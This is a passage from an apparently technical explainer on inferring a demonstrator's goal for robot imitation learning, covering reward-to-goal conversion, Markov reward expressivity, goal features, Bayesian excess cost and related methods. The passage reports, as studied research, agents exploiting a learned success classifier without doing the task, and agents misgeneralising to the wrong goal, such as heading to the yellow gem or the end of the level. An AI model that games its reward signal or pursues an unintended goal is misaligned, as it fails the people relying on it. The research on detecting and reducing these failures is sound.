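Zheng and colleagues give two reasons. The conversion makes the data noisier by turning a reward that the agent sees at every step into a rare random event, and it removes the step-by-step guidance that helps an agent explore. Hindsight learning brought no clear benefit either, perhaps because practice at reaching squares on the grid does not help the agent reach a success state outside it.

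The exception was River Swim, in which an agent swims along a chain of states against a current. It earns 1 at the far end and a distracting 0.005 for turning back anywhere else. Q-learning on the original rewards did better on short rivers, but goal-conditioned Q-learning on the converted problem did as well or better on longer ones. The conversion may help with exploration over long distances, although one small environment is weak evidence.

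### Why the theorem does not settle the hypothesis

The conversion would be of little use to an imitator even if it had worked well in every experiment, because it gives different tasks the same goal. For example, bringing tea to the table without crossing the rug and putting an empty cup in the sink of the same kitchen would both have the success state as their goal. A robot that inferred that the demonstrator wanted to reach the success state would learn nothing about which task it was watching.

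The transition probabilities now contain all the information about the task. In the room of 100 squares, the 500 unknown rewards become 500 unknown probabilities of success. These are no easier to infer from the demonstration, because the person walked through a real kitchen, where there is no success state and episodes do not end at random. To build the converted room, the robot would first need the reward function, which goal inference was supposed to make unnecessary.

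The conversion also defeats the purpose of training in advance. A goal-conditioned policy can pursue a new goal without more training because the environment stays the same from task to task. The conversion creates a new environment for each task, so the robot would have to train again after every demonstration, which zero-shot imitation rules out.

The goal-as-summary hypothesis is therefore a different claim, because it requires a useful goal in a goal space that the designer fixed before the demonstration, and in an environment that does not depend on the task. Wantlin and colleagues cite the conversion and remark that the larger state space it requires "could be nontrivial to design in practice". The difficulty is in designing the new transition probabilities, since the conversion adds only two states.

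A more modest version of the same idea does help. The designer can add a yes/no record to the state that shows whether the robot has stepped on the rug. "Cup on the table, rug untouched" is then an ordinary goal state, and a robot that pursues it has to take the detour. The rule for updating the record is the same for every task, so the robot can still train in advance. But someone has to think of the rug beforehand, and each record doubles the number of states. With ten records, a room of 100 squares has 102,400 states.

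### Tasks that no reward can express

The theorem makes goals as expressive as rewards, so goals could describe every task if every task had a reward function. Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that every task has one. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that one can describe all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current step but not on anything earlier. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Going north everywhere is acceptable, and so is going east everywhere, but no reward based on the agent's position makes these policies better than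 every policy that mixes directions.

In another of their examples, the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. The same problem arises if a robot takes a red or blue cup from one cupboard, then a red or blue saucer from the next, and the person will accept any matching pair. Suppose the state records only where the robot is. The value of a pair is then the reward for the cup plus γ times the reward for the saucer. If each matching pair is worth V, the two together are worth 2V. The two mismatched pairs contain the same cups and saucers, so they also total 2V. At least one of them must therefore be worth V or more, so no reward can make both mismatched pairs worse than the matching ones.

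The difficulty disappears if the state also includes which cup the robot is holding, and "matching cup and saucer on the table" then becomes a goal state. Whether a task has a goal state therefore depends on what the state contains, so that needs to be specified first.

These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward fitted each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no fitting reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. To check a set efficiently, they calculated how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. They then used linear programming to look for a reward that separates the two groups.

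A simpler check is enough for goals. In a known room with 100 possible goals, a designer can compute the best policy for each goal and see whether any of them is acceptable. But a good result in one room doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that suits them all. In such cases, no single goal suits them all either, because a goal reward is a kind of reward.

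They also point out that a goal can lead to the right best policy and still not distinguish between ways of failing. In a small grid with a goal in one corner and a fire nearby, walking into the fire and standing still both score 0 on the task "reach the goal quickly", because neither reaches the goal. A tea robot with this kind of reward would attempt a delivery with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of scalding someone, because any chance of success scores higher than none.

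### What a preference must be like to fit a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from a person's preferences among possible histories and gambles over those histories. It proves that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

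| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two outcomes, even if only to say that she is indifferent | She cannot rank a quiet morning against a clean kitchen, and is not indifferent either |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C | She prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea |
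| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options does not change their order | She prefers ordinary tea for certain to a gamble on better tea, but takes the gamble once both carry the same extra risk of no tea |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst outcome is exactly as good as the middle one | She would accept no risk of a burn, however small, for better tea |
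| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures only scales the difference between them | She wants the red saucer after the red cup and the blue saucer after the blue one |

The last axiom is new, and it is what makes the reward Markov. If t is the first step and h is everything after it, the axioms guarantee a value function u with

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The first step can add a fixed amount and change how much the future counts, but it cannot reverse the order of two futures. A preference for matching crockery does reverse the order, because the first piece chosen changes which second piece is preferred. The two-state example from Abel and colleagues also reverses it, and Bowling and colleagues attribute that example to a violation of this axiom.

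Bowling and colleagues reject another of the 2021 examples entirely. In it, the designer prefers one policy to another, although the two differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. In their view, this is not a preference about outcomes, because both policies produce the same histories. This seems right for an imitator too, because someone watching the robot could never tell which policy it was following.

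The usual goal reward is a Markov reward, so a preference that violates one of the five axioms can't be written as a goal either, at least not without adding something to the state. But a preference can satisfy all five axioms and still not be expressible as a goal. For example, a person who dislikes each step on the rug by a fixed amount satisfies them, but no goal state in the original room captures her preference.

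*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions whether completeness is a reasonable requirement, since some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. It recommends treating reward as one of several languages for describing goals. People often want another language when they need to express constraints, attitudes to risk or a balance between several objectives.

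### Choosing a language for goals

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares such languages using a distinction from linguistics between the form of an expression and its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, since doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences unchanged. Its meaning comes from the preferences that the whole reward function represents. We can therefore ask both what a goal language can express and how easy it is to work with.

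Abel and Ho rate first-order logic, the usual form of goals in classical planning, as no more expressive than Markov rewards. Such a goal is typically a condition that a state either meets or does not, such as "cup upright on the table." They rate temporal logic, which can express the order of events, as more expressive than Markov rewards, along with average reward, constrained problems, and short programs that compute a reward. These ratings are coarse, and for one fixed room, a single goal state can express much less than a Markov reward, as the rug example shows.

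The comparison also explains why anyone would choose a limited language. Goals combine with each other and with new facts about the room in a way that copied movements do not. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned one route past a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another past the big piece and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big piece and miss both small ones, but if it combines the two goals and then plans, it collects all three.

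A limited language also leaves an imitator with fewer possible explanations of a single trajectory. The language should be only as rich as the task requires, so the designer has to examine the task first.

### Questions to ask about a task

1. Could the person judge the result from the final state alone? A look at the dishwasher shows whether it is full. A look at a piano afterwards does not show whether anyone played it well.
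2. Does the outcome have to last? A lamp should stay on all evening, but a doorbell needs only a moment. A robot that has learned to reach goals and stay there will keep its finger on the bell.
3. Would the person accept the fastest way of getting there? If she would object to a toss, a short cut or a loud noise, either the goal state is missing something or the task needs more than a goal.
4. Are some failures much worse than others? The goal reward treats a late cup of tea and a scalded guest alike if neither ends with tea on the table. When a failure could be serious, the robot needs a separate safeguard or a different kind of reward.
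5. Does the right choice now depend on something that happened earlier? If so, the state must contain a record of it, and the designer has to add the record before training.
6. Can the designer list the possible goals without knowing the task? "Cup on the table" and "cup in the sink" pass this test. "Task completed" fails it, because the robot would need to know the task to recognise that state.
7. Will the same description pick out the right outcome in the next room? "Cup on the table" may be ambiguous in a house with two tables, even if it was perfectly clear in the room where the person gave the demonstration.

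## Choosing which features count as the goal

When the tea demonstration ends, the cup stands upright on the table, close to a lamp. The person is at the window with empty hands, and a chair stands at an angle to the table. The final state includes all of this, although most of it has nothing to do with the tea. The designer has to decide before the demonstration which features a goal can include.

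### Goals that are too fine or too coarse

A goal is too fine if it includes features the person did not care about. If the goal always specifies the whole state, a robot that brings the tea will also turn the chair to the angle it had in the demonstration. Turning the chair wastes time in the original room, and in a room without that chair the robot cannot reach the goal.

A goal is too coarse if it leaves out something the person cared about. If goals include only the cup's position, the robot can lay the cup on its side on the table and still reach the goal.

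*Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri et al., 2024) gives a test that makes the two errors precise, although it was written for tasks on phones and websites. Task A *satisfies* task B if every reasonable way of completing A also completes B. For example, "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but the reverse is false because the ticket could be for a later train. When a goal is too fine, it satisfies what the person wanted, but what she wanted does not satisfy it. When a goal is too coarse, the reverse is true. Some goals have both faults, such as one that fixes the chair's angle but not whether the cup is upright.

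Coarse goals are probably the harder ones to notice. Anyone watching can see a robot fussing over a chair, whereas a robot with a coarse goal may carry cups upright for months out of habit, until a new situation makes it easier to lay one down. But fine goals can do harm too, for example if someone is sitting on the chair. (Damage on the way to the goal, known as side effects, belongs with constraints, which have a later section.)

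### What one final state leaves open

The last frame of the demonstration fits "cup on the table", "cup near the lamp" and "hand empty". A second scene could show which of these the person wanted. Suppose she comes through the door with a cup. A sideboard is right beside her, the table is across the room, and the lamp is now on a shelf. If she only wants her hand free, she will put the cup on the sideboard. If she wants the cup near the lamp, she will take it to the shelf.

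The number of possible goals doubles with each feature the robot records. Suppose it records ten yes/no features, and a goal is any set of features that must have the values they had at the end. The last frame then fits all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible goals. If the person succeeds again in a second scene and the two final frames agree on only four features, the goal can include only those four, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. A second demonstration in the same room with the same result would not eliminate any of the goals.

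With only one demonstration, the missing information about which features count as the goal has to come from the path, the designer, or what the robot learned on other tasks.

### Using the path to interpret the final state

In the tea example, the path is good evidence against "hand empty", because the person could have put the cup back on the counter without taking a step. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of evidence on videos of people acting out cooking tasks in a mock kitchen. The person had to pour tomato soup or spam into a bowl and cook it on a stove, but a cracker box, mustard bottle or sugar box blocked one of these steps. In half of the 24 tasks, the goal included a new place for the blocking object, while in the rest the object only had to be out of the way. Each task had four videos, for a total of 96.

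The system tracks the objects and cuts the video into segments in which one object moves. It records what each movement made true, such as "cracker box in storage", and then compares two explanations: the person wanted the box in storage, or she wanted it out of the way of a later movement. The better explanation is the one under which she wasted less effort.

Suppose a 20 cm push would have cleared the way for the bowl, but the demonstrator carried the box 50 cm, the shortest distance to the storage area. Wanting to store the box is the better explanation, because clearing the way didn't require the extra 30 cm. Now suppose the storage area begins 10 cm behind the box, and she moved the box 30 cm, the least that would clear the way. Wanting to clear the way is now the better explanation, even though the box again ends up in storage and the final frame could be the same in both cases.

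Finally, the system drops any fact that only prepared for a later one, and the remaining facts make up the goal. Huang and colleagues compared this inferred goal with the true goal. In the table below, precision is the share of a method's selected facts that belonged to the true goal, and recall is the share of the true goal's facts that the method selected.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Exactly the right goal |
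|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the final frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Everything the person's actions made true | 0.74 | 0.96 | 24% |
| Recurrent neural network trained on other videos | 0.72 | 0.56 | 17% |
| Graphical model of goals and actions | 0.76 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Path compared with the apparent goal only | 0.90 | 0.84 | 29% |
| Path compared with both explanations | 0.88 | 0.91 | 47% |

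Less than a third of the facts true at the end were part of the goal, and treating the whole final frame as the goal never gave exactly the right answer. Considering both explanations helped most with facts about the blocking objects, where the full method scored 0.76 on a combined measure of precision and recall and no other method scored above 0.57.

The full method still got more than half of the goals wrong. Its advantage may be smaller in an ordinary kitchen, because all of these tasks had an object in the way. Huang and colleagues also assume that demonstrators try to make their intentions clear, which someone just making dinner may not do.

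A robot arm in a real kitchen also received one inferred goal. The person in the video had moved the sugar box, but the robot cooked the spam without touching the box, because it was not in the way in the robot's kitchen.

The same path can fit more than one goal. If the lamp stands on the table, a direct walk there is equally efficient for "cup on the table" and "cup near the lamp". The method can also choose only from facts the designer listed, so it cannot infer "cup upright" if that fact is not on the list.

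### States, coordinates and images

The simplest choice is to define a goal as a full state. The designer does not have to pick features, and every state the robot visits can serve as a training goal. But these goals are nearly always too specific. They may even include the demonstrator's posture, which a robot with a different body cannot copy.

The designer can instead choose a few coordinates, such as the position and tilt of the cup. This works well if the designer knows what kinds of task to expect. The policy can still take the full state as input. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, for example, the horizontal position is enough to describe the goal, but the policy needs all the joint angles to make the robot walk there.

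Some tasks also need velocities in the goal. "Run forward" can be described by a forward speed of two metres per second but not by any position, and a robot trained to reach and hold that speed would keep running. Adding "cup at rest" to the goal would also rule out the toss that sends the cup sliding off the table. But each extra coordinate is another feature that can match by accident. Wantlin and colleagues tried wider goal spaces on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with results given in a later section.

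A photograph of the desired result is easy to supply and needs no list of features. It is also the most detailed way to specify a goal, because it includes the light and shadows as well as the object of interest, such as a chair.

### Learned representations of goals

A robot can learn to ignore some of these details. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by how long it takes to reach it from each state. In a corridor of three squares, the right-hand end becomes (2, 1, 0) and the middle becomes (1, 0, 1). The paper proves that this list contains enough information for an optimal goal-reaching policy. It also proves that two observations of the same underlying state have the same list, as long as no observation could come from two different states. Two photographs of the same room in different light would therefore describe the same goal.

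This removes the light from the goal, but not the chair. A robot that can turn the chair needs at least one step to get from one angle to the other, so the two rooms have different lists. This is right for a general-purpose robot, since someone may want the chair turned on another day. But it means knowing how the room works is not enough to decide what the person wanted.

In practice the full list is too long, so Park and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the distances from two short vectors, one for the current state and one for the goal. The goal's vector then serves as its description. With one standard training algorithm, replacing the raw goal state with this vector raised the average score on 13 simulated tasks from 34 to 41. The score rose from 35 to 60 for moving two cubes but fell from 47 to 31 for dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot.

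With camera images, the learned description did at least as well as the raw goal image on five of seven tasks. On the other two, both puzzles, it scored 0, while the raw image scored 22 and 65. Park and colleagues think this happened because their policy receives the goal already condensed and cannot compare the current image directly with the goal image. When they made the raw-image policy process the two images separately, its puzzle scores also fell to 0.

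To learn that the chair does not matter, the robot needs evidence from other tasks. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) presented an early way to supply it. For a robot that arranges objects, they trained a classifier to recognize success on 122 tasks, such as placing one object to the left of another, with about 25 images of success and 45 of failure for each task. The robot's arm was in a random position in every image, so the classifier could learn that the arm was irrelevant. It then needed only five images of success to learn a new goal.

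Xie and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated 3D world, where an agent had to find a particular object. The agent succeeded in 77.8% of trials with the classifier, but in only 33.0% when it was rewarded for how closely its view matched a success image, pixel by pixel.

The classifier had two weaknesses. When the robot arranged real objects, the most common cause of failure was the presence of other, unfamiliar objects. Xie and colleagues also found that in a simulated rope task, the agent often earned a high score from the classifier without forming the right shape. An agent can exploit a classifier's mistakes just as it can exploit errors in a learned reward.

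The designer still chooses which features count, but now does so by choosing the training tasks. If the cup's tilt didn't matter in any of them, the classifier may learn to ignore it.

### Goals in words

A description in words can be as detailed as the task requires. "Tea on the table" leaves out the chair without anyone having to exclude it, and "tea on the table, by the lamp" adds a detail when it matters. The robot needs a way to tell which states fit the description, and it still has to infer the right description from one demonstration.

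The best measurements of this come from screen recordings of people carrying out written instructions on websites and Android phones. Berkovitch and colleagues showed only the recordings to other people and AI models and asked them to infer each instruction. An answer was a *match* if fulfilling it would also fulfill the instruction, and vice versa. It was a *partial match* if this held in only one direction, meaning the answer was too specific or too general. For example, a search for a large dining table matches a search for one that seats 10 to 12 if the website treats that size as large.

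| Who wrote the answer | Websites: match | Websites: partial match | Android: match | Android: partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 13% | 76% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 57% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 59% | 19% |

Gemini tended to give too much detail and GPT-4 too little. The human scores come from only two people, who each described 50 recordings of each kind.

On Android, these two people matched each other 94% of the time but matched the instruction only 76% of the time. Agreement between observers is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right goal. Many of the errors occurred because the goal was already met at the start. If the instruction was to turn on the Wi-Fi and it was already on, the recording showed only a visit to the settings page, and people described the task as showing the settings. Similarly, if the person in the kitchen also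 wanted the window closed and it already was, an observer would miss that part of the goal.

Other errors came from features that coincided, as with the table and the lamp. One shopper chose a truck because it was the only one with 12-inch wheels. It was also the cheapest, and the observers wrongly assumed that price was the reason.

In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) scored inferred goals fact by fact. "Book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday" contains three facts, so an answer can be partly right. In their method, a small model summarises each step of the recording, and a second, specially trained model combines the summaries into a goal. On websites, the method raised the combined score for precision and recall from 0.66 to 0.75, slightly above the 0.73 of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

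Cohen and colleagues found that the answers both omitted facts from the true goal and included facts that were not part of it. The summaries left out 16% of the facts in the true goal, and the second step lost 18% of the rest. Of the facts in the answers, 8% were invented, and 20% of the remainder came from the summaries but were not part of the goal. Cohen and colleagues treat the human scores of 80% and 76% as a practical upper limit and describe them as agreement between people, but the scores measure agreement with the original instruction.

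Everyday phone use is harder to interpret because people pursue one goal after another. In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested models on a smartphone manufacturer's recordings of 90 people who had noted their own intentions, using stretches with five intentions in a row. After training on this kind of data, the best small models correctly divided every stretch by intention. This may be easier than it sounds, because people recorded their intentions when they switched apps. The models' descriptions of the intentions had an average similarity of only about 0.5 out of 1 to what people had written. This score can't be compared with a match rate, because "book a table for two" and "book a table for ten" are similar sentences that describe different goals.

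The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. But even a perfect model could not infer from the recording that the shopper cared about the wheels.

### When training leaves the goal ambiguous

An agent's own training can leave its goal ambiguous in the same way. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in mazes. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The reward during training was correct, but "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" received the same reward.

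*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. A tea robot could have this problem even after inferring the right goal. If every table in its training was white, its policy for "cup on the table" may be a policy for putting cups on white surfaces.

The most direct remedy is to vary the training scenes, which serves the same purpose as the second scene in the tea example. In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the end and usually ignored coins placed elsewhere. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last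 fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Training can also favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, using methods described in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). An agent with the wrong goal does badly on levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so it trains on more of them. In a maze game where the cheese was almost always in one corner, this was enough to teach the agent to seek the cheese rather than the corner, even when only 1% of the available levels distinguished the two goals. The designer still has to include a few such levels, either by anticipating the difference or by varying the levels widely enough to produce it by chance.

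More recent work tries to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, sometimes adding a second stage of training with a second target. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, most of them unlike the training targets. The agents' choices were consistent enough that, in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second target did not have.

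Brown and Young's model could predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history alone, even for agents with two training stages, although it had been fitted only to agents with one. Their agents usually followed shape over colour, whereas the agent in the yellow-line maze followed colour. Which feature an agent follows therefore seems to depend on the details of the set-up. So far the predictions cover only small mazes and one type of neural network.

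## Computing which goal explains the trajectory

Once the designer has fixed the goal space, the robot has to work out which goal best explains what the demonstrator did. It can do this with Bayes' rule, as the observer does in Baker and colleagues' model.

### From Bayes' rule to excess cost

For a goal g and a trajectory τ, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) · P(τ | g)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of goal g before the robot sees the demonstration. The sign ∝ means the robot still has to scale the results so that they add up to 1 across the goal space. The scaled results are the *posterior*, the probability of each goal given the demonstration.

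P(τ | g) comes from the maximum-entropy model, in which a path's probability increases exponentially with its total reward, here R_g(τ). The posterior becomes

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) · exp(R_g(τ)) / Z_g

The *normaliser* Z_g is the sum of exp(R_g) over all the paths the demonstrator could have taken from the same start, each weighted by the probability of its chance events. It is larger for goals that are easy to reach, because many paths collect a high reward. Wantlin and colleagues describe it as a kind of average reward over all possible trajectories. A demonstration is evidence for a goal if it collects more of that goal's reward than this average.

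In a small room, the robot can compute the normaliser by adding up the weights of paths one step at a time. This is rarely practical for a robot arm, and even on a simple grid the sum can be infinite. With four moves per square and a reward of −1 per step, each extra step multiplies the number of paths by about four but divides each path's weight by only 2.72.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, used a score that avoids the sum. They wanted robots to move in ways that people could interpret, and they assumed that observers expect efficient movement. Suppose the person has moved from s to q. If she wants g, she still has to get from q to g, and the exact formula adds up all the ways she could do so. The approximation keeps only the cheapest one. It also replaces the normaliser with the cheapest path from s to g, which gives

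P(path so far | g) ≈ exp(−excess cost)

excess cost = C(path so far) + C\*(q → g) − C\*(s → g)

C is the cost of a path, and C\* is the minimum path cost. The excess cost is the effort the demonstrator would have wasted if g were her goal. Huang and colleagues used a similar measure of wasted effort to work out why someone had moved a box. Two shortest-path searches, one from s and one from q, give the excess cost of every goal in the goal space.

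### A worked example

Suppose a person starts at square (0,0) of a grid and can move one square up, down, left or right, with a reward of −1 for each move. She is heading either for A at (4,0), four steps away, or for B at (2,3), five steps away. The two goals have equal priors.

| What she does | Excess cost for A | Excess cost for B | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps right, to (2,0) | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
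| A third step right, to (3,0) | 3 + 1 − 4 = 0 | 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Instead, an 8-step detour to A through (0,−2) and (4,−2) | 8 + 0 − 4 = 4 | 8 + 5 − 5 = 8 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

After two steps right, she is on a shortest path to both goals, so her movement does not favour either. A robot that left out the normaliser would compare total costs of 4 and 5 and give A a probability of 0.73. It would have given A the same probability before she moved, because A is closer. With the normaliser, A becomes more probable than B only at the third step, which takes her away from B.

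These numbers also depend on the priors and on how randomly the robot expects her to act. If she goes to A nine times out of ten, A has a probability of 0.90 after two steps and 0.99 after three. With equal priors and a penalty of only 0.25 per step, which makes her expected actions more random, the third step raises the probability of A only to 0.62.

The approximation also doesn't account for the number of good paths to each goal. Only one shortest path leads to A, but ten lead to B, and only one of the ten begins with two steps right. If she chose evenly among the shortest paths, two steps right would be ten times as likely for A as for B, and A's probability would be 0.91 instead of 0.50. The approximation may still be more accurate for real people, who tend to walk in straight lines rather than choose randomly among zigzags. But the posterior can depend heavily on how we assume people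 choose among equally short routes.

### High confidence in a poor explanation

In the last row of the table, A has a probability of 0.98 although the person took twice as many steps as she needed to get there. Her path fits A poorly, with a score of exp(−4), or about 0.02, but it fits B even worse, with a score of exp(−8), or about 0.0003. A's probability is high because the posterior only compares the goals with each other.

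The robot should therefore always check the best goal's excess cost as well as its probability. To set a threshold, the designer can measure the excess cost of demonstrations whose goals are known. Comparing the excess cost with the length of the trip helps, since four wasted steps matter more on a four-step walk than on a hundred-step one.

The path's detour, which is its cost minus the lowest cost of getting from s to q, helps to find the cause. No goal can have a lower excess cost than this, however large the goal space. For the 8-step path, the detour is 8 − 4 = 4, so adding squares to the goal space could not bring the excess cost below 4. Something other than a destination must explain the path, such as randomness or a reason to avoid the squares in between (a later section considers this possibility).

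Now suppose she walks four squares to the left instead. The excess cost is 8 for both A and B, so each has a probability of 0.50. But the path's own detour is 0, which means she walked efficiently to a place that is missing from the goal space.

The designer can also build the check into the posterior by adding a "none of these goals" option with a fixed score. If this option is scored like a goal with an excess cost of 2, its posterior probability is only 0.06 after two steps right, but 0.88 after the detour. The choice of 2 is arbitrary, but leaving the option out means assuming that the demonstrator always has one of the listed goals.

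The check cannot detect a concern that had no effect on the path. If the rug had been on the other side of the room, the person would have walked straight to the table with an excess cost of 0, however much she cared about the rug.

### Rewarding the states the person visited

Some methods infer what the demonstrator wanted without a normaliser. The best known is the *forward-backward method*, which trains an agent in advance to have a good policy ready for any reward function. In training, the agent learns how much discounted time each of a large family of policies would spend in each state. To imitate a demonstrator, it can then assign a reward to each state the demonstrator visited, with higher rewards for states visited more often, and follow the policy for that reward function.

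Wantlin and colleagues prove that this can go wrong even if training has worked perfectly. Their example has two states, which could be a hall and a kitchen separated by a stiff door. In the hall, a person can stay or try the door, which opens half the time. Once in the kitchen, she stays there. If she wants to be in the kitchen, she tries the door at every step until it opens.

With a discount factor γ, the hall's share of her discounted time is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2). At γ = 0.5, the hall's share is 0.67 and the kitchen's is 0.33, so the method gives the hall the higher reward. The best policy for that reward is to stay in the hall and never try the door. This error occurs whenever γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.9, the hall's share is 0.18, and the method correctly infers that she wants to be in the kitchen.

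Discounts below 2/3 are unusual, but the limit is higher for doors that open less often. If the door opens with probability p at each try, the error occurs whenever γ is below 1/(1 + p), so a door that opens one time in a hundred causes it even at γ = 0.99. The method is most likely to fail on goals that are hard to reach, because the person spends most of her time trying to reach them.

The normaliser corrects for this difficulty. Suppose she gets through the door on her third try, so her three steps end in the hall, the hall and the kitchen. With a reward of 1 for each step that ends at the goal, she collects 2 if her goal was the hall and 1 if it was the kitchen. Without the normaliser, the hall would get a probability of 0.73. But the hall's normaliser is 78.6, compared with 22.0 for the kitchen, because staying in the hall is easy. The scores are e²/78.6 = 0.094 for the hall and e/22.0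 = 0.123 for the kitchen, which gives the kitchen a probability of 0.57.

The proof applies to only some of the ways the forward-backward method can imitate. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) tested several on 21 simulated tasks, such as walking and navigating a maze, with one demonstration per task. It scored each by the agent's reward as a percentage of the expert's.

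| How the agent uses the demonstration | Does the proof apply? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the states the expert visited | Yes, with discounted visits | 68.8% |
| Does the same, but limits the size of the rewards | Yes, as a close variant | 68.5% |
| Chooses the policy most likely to produce the recorded actions | No | 68.2% |
| Chooses the policy whose future visits best match the expert's | No | 50.9% |
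| Matches visits by comparing one step with the next | No | 59.1% |
| Keeps aiming for the state ten steps ahead in the recording | No | 76.6% |

In the hall example, an agent that copied the person's actions or matched her visits would try the door, because staying in the hall never leads to the kitchen.

Even when it rewards visited states, Pirotta and colleagues' method differs from the one in the proof. It counts visits without discounting and divides each state's share of the demonstration by its share of the training data. In a ten-step recording of the person at the door, only about 10% of steps end in the hall. If the training data came from equally short periods of random exploration, about 28% of those steps would end in the hall. Dividing by the training data would then roughly normalise the counts, and the method would correctly favour the kitchen. But if the agent had explored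 for 1,000 steps at a time, it would have spent nearly all of them in the kitchen. The hall would then be rare in the training data, so its reward would be more than thirty times the kitchen's. The same kind of error can therefore occur without discounting, depending on how the agent explored.

This error does not seem to have been a serious problem in the 21 tasks, since rewarding visited states scored about as well as copying actions. This is probably because an expert that walks or runs spends most of its time doing what earns the reward. The proof is a good reason to avoid the rule for goals that take many attempts, but not to reject the forward-backward method as a whole.

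The proof seems to have no published reply, though some related methods avoid the problem. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), a later paper on forward-backward imitation, looks for the task whose policy matches the expert's. *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2024) matches the demonstrator's visits without turning them into a reward, and needs only one demonstration, which need not include actions.

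### Taking the last state as the goal

The simplest shortcut is the *last-state rule*, which takes the final state of the demonstration as the goal. It needs no model of the demonstrator and works well if she goes to her goal and stays there. Wantlin and colleagues call it a strong baseline for demonstrators that pursue a goal state. In their tests with a simulated four-legged robot and two robot arms, the demonstrator could reach every goal and remain there.

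The last-state rule fails when the goal is only momentary, as with the tossed ball mentioned earlier or a jump, which ends with the robot back on the ground. Its answer also depends on when the recording stops. If the recording stops after the person's third step to the right in the grid example, the rule gives (3,0), whereas the posterior is highest for A.

If the goal space included every square, excess cost would not favour the last state either. After three steps right, (3,0), (4,0) and (5,0) all have an excess cost of 0, because she could be on her way to any of them. Stopping at (3,0) would distinguish it from the other two. If waiting has the same cost per step as walking, standing still there for three steps raises the excess cost of (4,0) and (5,0) to 3 but leaves that of (3,0) at 0. The last-state rule is therefore much safer if the recording continues for a few seconds after she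 has finished.

### When the demonstrator fails or turns back

Suppose the person drops the cup halfway to the table. Under the last-state rule, we would infer that she wanted a broken cup on the floor. Excess cost fails too. Because that cup of tea can no longer reach the table, the excess cost of her real goal becomes infinite and the goal's probability falls to zero.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) handles such failures by modelling a person who plans only a limited distance ahead. She searches for a plan until she reaches a random limit on effort, carries out the most promising partial plan she found, and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It gives more weight to guesses that predict her next move, and extends a plan only when she reaches the end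 of it or departs from it.

In one test, an agent has to collect one of three gems in a maze where each key opens a single door. One trajectory shows the agent using its only key on a door near the blue gem and then getting stuck. A planner that looked far enough ahead would have fetched two more keys first. The model still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted planner could easily make this mistake.

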